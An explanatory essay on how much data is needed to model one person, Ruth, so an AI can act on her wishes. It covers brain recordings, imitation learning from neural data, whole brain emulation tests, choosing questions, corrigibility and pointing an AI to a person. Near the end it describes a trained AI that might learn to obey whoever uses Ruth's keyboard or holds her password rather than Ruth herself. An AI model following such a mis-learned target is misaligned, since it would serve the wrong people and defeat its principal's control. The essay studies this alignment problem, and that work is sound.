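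Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that all voluntary actions originate in brain activity, so a complete record of that activity would contain everything that behaviour reveals and much more. Donoso calls this the "generative brain principle". Real recordings capture only part of the activity, but computers can already use them to reconstruct some imagined or attempted speech. Donoso wants to add such data to the training of large general-purpose models rather than use it to model one person.

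Even a perfect recording would leave gaps in a model of Ruth, because it covers only what happened while it was running. If she did once promise any large inheritance to her father's hospice, but nothing on the forty charity forms reminds her of it, her brain activity may show no trace of the promise even though the memory is still stored in her brain.

### Raw bits and useful bits

*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training models on brain recordings and behaviour together until they behave just like the original animal, without anyone having to explain how its brain works. Mitelut calculates that recording fifteen rodents continuously for two years, at 128 places in the brain, would provide about 100 trillion readings, roughly the number of text tokens he estimates were used to train GPT-4.

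The table compares such recordings with behaviour, assuming that each reading takes 16 bits to store.

| Source | Channels | Readings per second on each | Raw bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp recording by Aquino and colleagues | 64 | 2,048 | 2.1 million |
| Rodent recording proposed by Mitelut | 128 | 1,000 | 2.0 million |
| Human behaviour | – | – | about 10 |

Nobody could learn everything Ruth remembers from eight minutes of scalp recording, even though a recording at 2.1 million bits per second produces a billion bits in that time, roughly Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. Many of those bits are redundant, because readings taken a thousandth of a second apart are nearly identical and neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same activity. Much of what remains comes from muscles, electrical interference and brain activity unrelated to her choices.

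Bits from a recording are useful if they reduce uncertainty about what Ruth will do. Once an observer knows that she chooses the food bank 90% of the time, a recording can supply at most 0.47 bits about which box she will tick next. But it could reveal much more about her policy. An observer who thought rates of 90% and 50% equally likely would need between nine and thirteen forms, on average, to reach odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the correct rate. With a recording that showed how close each decision was, one form might be enough.

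That would cut the number of forms about tenfold, though the recording has about 200,000 times as many raw bits per second as behaviour. Nobody knows whether recordings can supply 100 useful bits per second, but if they did, the minimum time to determine a billion arbitrary bits would fall from 3.2 years to about four months.

Mitelut suggests that fairly coarse recordings might be enough, partly because surgeons can make a patient speak or feel a desire to act by stimulating a patch of brain, without controlling individual neurons. This is weak evidence because a simple stimulus can trigger a complex response while containing almost none of the information in it, just as pressing a button on a music player starts a song.

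### Predicting from older recordings

A recording made a tenth of a second before Ruth ticks a box makes the tick easy to predict, because she has probably already decided. A model trained only on such recordings would learn to detect her decisions, not to reach them as she does. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes a way round this:

1. Record a person's brain activity and other bodily signals along with their actions.
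2. Train a new network to predict each action from the latest recording.
3. Give the network increasingly outdated recordings, so that it has to work out what has happened in the person's brain since.

If the recording is a minute old, the network has to compute how Ruth's state has changed since then. A network that could do this over any interval would be a working copy of her, even though nobody had scanned her brain.

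Starting with fresh recordings also addresses an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that predicting somebody takes more ability than being them. A copy of Ruth only has to make each choice once, but a predictor has to give the probability of every option. A predictor that worked by running a copy would need about 900 runs to estimate a probability of 90% to within about one percentage point. Training might therefore produce a network that finds the probabilities in some cleverer way, and that network might behave quite differently from Ruth in new situations. But if the recording practically determines what she does next, one run is enough, and a plain copy predicts as well as anything else. Wyeth hopes that training will then produce a copy.

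This advantage shrinks as the recordings get older. The lowest possible loss on a charity form is close to zero with a fresh recording, but rises to about 0.47 bits, the loss of the true policy, with a very old one. With old recordings, the network therefore has to estimate real probabilities again, during the stages of training that are meant to teach it Ruth's decision process. It may already be simulating her by then. Wyeth offers the plan as a sketch, though, and has no experiments to show this.

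He also advises against adapting a large language model, because a system built without one probably won't be much smarter than the person if the method fails. But a new network starts without what a language model has learned from other people. In the earlier example, where people shared a billion bits and each had a million of their own, the new network would have to learn about a thousand times as much from Ruth, unless it first trained on recordings of many other people.

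In the discussion of the post, one participant points out that Ruth's brain state changes between recordings and that researchers can't observe most of it. She might fill in identical forms on Monday and Thursday while in quite different states. Unless she wears sensors all the time, it is hard to keep the model matched to her current state, and the participant says it is unclear how much more data would make up for this.

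Wyeth considers Ruth's surroundings the biggest obstacle. If the recording is an hour old and a solicitor phoned her twenty minutes ago, the network needs to receive what she heard. Otherwise it has to predict the call, which means modelling the solicitor as well. Its input therefore has to include everything outside Ruth that affects what she does. Wyeth thinks this requires a very carefully constructed environment, and isn't sure how difficult that would be in practice. An environment simple enough to record completely would also be unlike most of the situations in her life.

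### Imitating someone who learns

Ruth also learns between recordings, which matters more as the gap grows. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that today's networks can't imitate human learning over long periods. Ruth's brain keeps changing its connections as she learns, but developers freeze a network's parameters when training ends, so the network has to reproduce the effects of those changes using only its temporary activity.

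Byrnes's example is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on records of another program learning to play an Atari game. To keep improving as that program did, the transformer would have to work through millions of updates to that program's parameters while its own parameters stayed fixed. He thinks language models are good at imitating a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of learning introductory category theory, but not at imitating how the person changes during that month.

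Some commenters reply that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, so a long text might substitute for new parameters. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a language model that has never encountered linear algebra gets a textbook on it. The book's concepts build on each other, and the model has a limited number of steps to process them before it produces each word. Reading its own notes doesn't help, because it has to process those under the same limit. He predicts that the model would fail to extend the subject, but nobody has run the experiment.

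This dispute matters a great deal for a model meant to reflect for a century, though hardly at all for predicting Ruth's next charity form. Wyeth agrees that running a learned copy for a long time would require a much better theory of how networks can acquire a person's way of learning.

### Copying the brain from a scan

Whole brain emulation would replace most of this learning with a copy of the brain's structure. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume it is feasible and describe the most likely route, which is to image the brain under microscopes, use computers to trace its neurons and synapses, and turn the result into a simulation. If the scan captured whatever stores memories, the copy would include Ruth's promise about the hospice even if she never thought of it during the recordings.

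A wiring diagram alone doesn't determine what a circuit does. For example, a neuron that receives connections from three others might fire when any one of them does, or only when all three fire at once, depending on how many signals it needs. The wiring is the same either way. If a circuit has a thousand such neurons, each needing either one signal or three, its diagram is consistent with 2^1,000 different circuits.

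Linssen and Koene therefore say that modellers also need to know the cells' properties. Modellers could infer some of these from a cell's structure or use additional scans with stains for particular molecules. They might also have to adjust the remaining unknowns until the network can perform its task, a point for which Linssen and Koene cite Lappalainen and colleagues (2024). Fitting is easier when cells share properties. If the thousand cells belong to ten types, and all the cells of a type need the same number of signals, only 1,024 possible circuits remain. But a circuit adjusted until it can recognise a face may not recognise faces the way Ruth's brain does.

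The scan may also contain mistakes. When researchers checked a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain by hand, they found signs that it had missed some connections. In a person, Linssen and Koene warn, such omissions could erase or distort memories. The simulation can introduce errors too. If its time steps are too long, neurons may fire together when real ones wouldn't. Shorter steps solve this, but halving their length typically doubles the computation.

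Someone would still need behavioural tests to find out whether such errors mattered. Linssen and Koene recommend testing the copy's memory, planning, language and movement, along with its recall of particular events in the person's life. The copy should perform no better than the original person, and no worse, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. By the rule of three, if the copy correctly recalls 300 randomly chosen memories, the user can be 95% confident that it has lost fewer than 1% of Ruth's memories, but the promise could still be among those lost.

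Passing every test is, in their words, a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition for a faithful copy. Becoming an emulation might itself change someone's personality and goals, which is a reason to run the first tests immediately afterwards. Imaging a brain in this much detail currently requires slicing it up, so Ruth would have to take her own tests before the scan, and nobody could ask her later whether a surprising answer from the copy was right.

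Linssen and Koene still expect a detailed copy of the mechanism to work better in unfamiliar situations than a model fitted to behaviour. They compare a forecast based on recent temperatures with a simulation of the atmosphere. Both might give the same forecast for tomorrow, but the simulation should do better in weather unlike anything in the records. This is a good reason to prefer an emulation for the inheritance, if the emulation includes the mechanisms that matter for that decision.

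### Choosing what to ask

While Ruth is available, asking her is much easier. Suppose she would send the inheritance abroad if a pound did at least t times as much good there as at home, where t is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. If each question tests a randomly chosen multiple, finding t takes about 1,500 questions on average, because both t and t − 1 have to come up. If each question instead halves the remaining possibilities, ten are enough. If she gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, each answer would provide at most 0.71 bits of information, and finding t would take at least 14 questions on average.

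Choosing questions well doesn't always help this much. Determining a billion arbitrary bits still takes at least a billion yes-or-no answers. Halving also doesn't work when each answer rules out only a few possibilities, as with the combination lock, where a wrong code rules out only itself.

The larger reduction in data comes from not having to learn most of the bits. Ruth can decide about the inheritance herself when it arrives, so a model of her routine choices doesn't need to cover it. If the model makes twenty choices a day and has enough evidence for 99% of them, it needs to consult her only about once every five days. It does have to identify the other 1% reliably, and the learner that asks when its candidates disagree tries to do this.

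Wyeth similarly says that an unfinished copy should know it is incomplete and should want people to complete it. Alignment researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction in this way. Wyeth thinks corrigibility would matter less as the technology improved, and that an instant, perfect scan might make it unnecessary. He also accepts that a learned copy may need to keep consulting the original person as it begins to act in the world, though he thinks this would be hard to get right.

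Correction works best when mistakes are easy to notice and undo. Ruth can return the wrong tea, but she might not notice a bad investment for years. She also can't correct her mistaken beliefs about prices abroad unless something alerts her to them, so her answers still leave her preferences ambiguous.

### Pointing to a person

Someone could try to point an AI to Ruth as the person whose wishes it should follow, instead of describing her to it. Singling out one of 8 billion living people takes 33 bits, compared with perhaps a billion for a full description. In the discussion of his post, Wyeth accepts that a pointer to him is probably much simpler than a model of him. But he thinks the pointer would be very difficult to construct, and he can see how to build the model by imitation learning.

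A pointer is short because, like a library's shelf number, it gives only the location of the information. A shelf number is useful only to someone who can get into the library, and 33 bits are enough only for an AI that can already tell people apart and find out about them. The AI still has to learn about Ruth, but it can look for only what each decision requires, so nobody has to supply all the information in advance. If she changes her mind, the pointer still refers to her, while a stored description becomes out of date.

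One participant in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes letting an AI learn to predict the world, including the people in it, and then extracting its model of a particular person, such as Ruth. That model could draw on everything the AI knew about physics and psychology, and researchers could extract it again as Ruth changed. It could also help to answer what she would do if she knew about things she hadn't seen. But the AI might not label the part of its model that represents Ruth, so somebody would have to work out which part that is, a problem researchers call *ontology identification*. The participant expects this approach to be harder than imitation learning, because it probably requires solving that problem and inventing new learning algorithms.

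Training an AI on examples could leave it with a pointer to the wrong thing. Suppose developers reward it for carrying out instructions that Ruth types. The rules "obey Ruth" and "obey whoever uses this keyboard" fit those examples equally well, and differ only when somebody else uses the keyboard. The developers could add examples in which other people type, but the AI might then learn to obey whoever has Ruth's password.

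Even a pointer to the right person doesn't specify whether the AI should follow what she does, what she says or what she wants. Wyeth thinks a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, so working out what those values imply would practically require running a copy of that mind. If he is right, an AI that started with the 33 bits would still have to learn most of the billion before it could act well for Ruth in unfamiliar situations.
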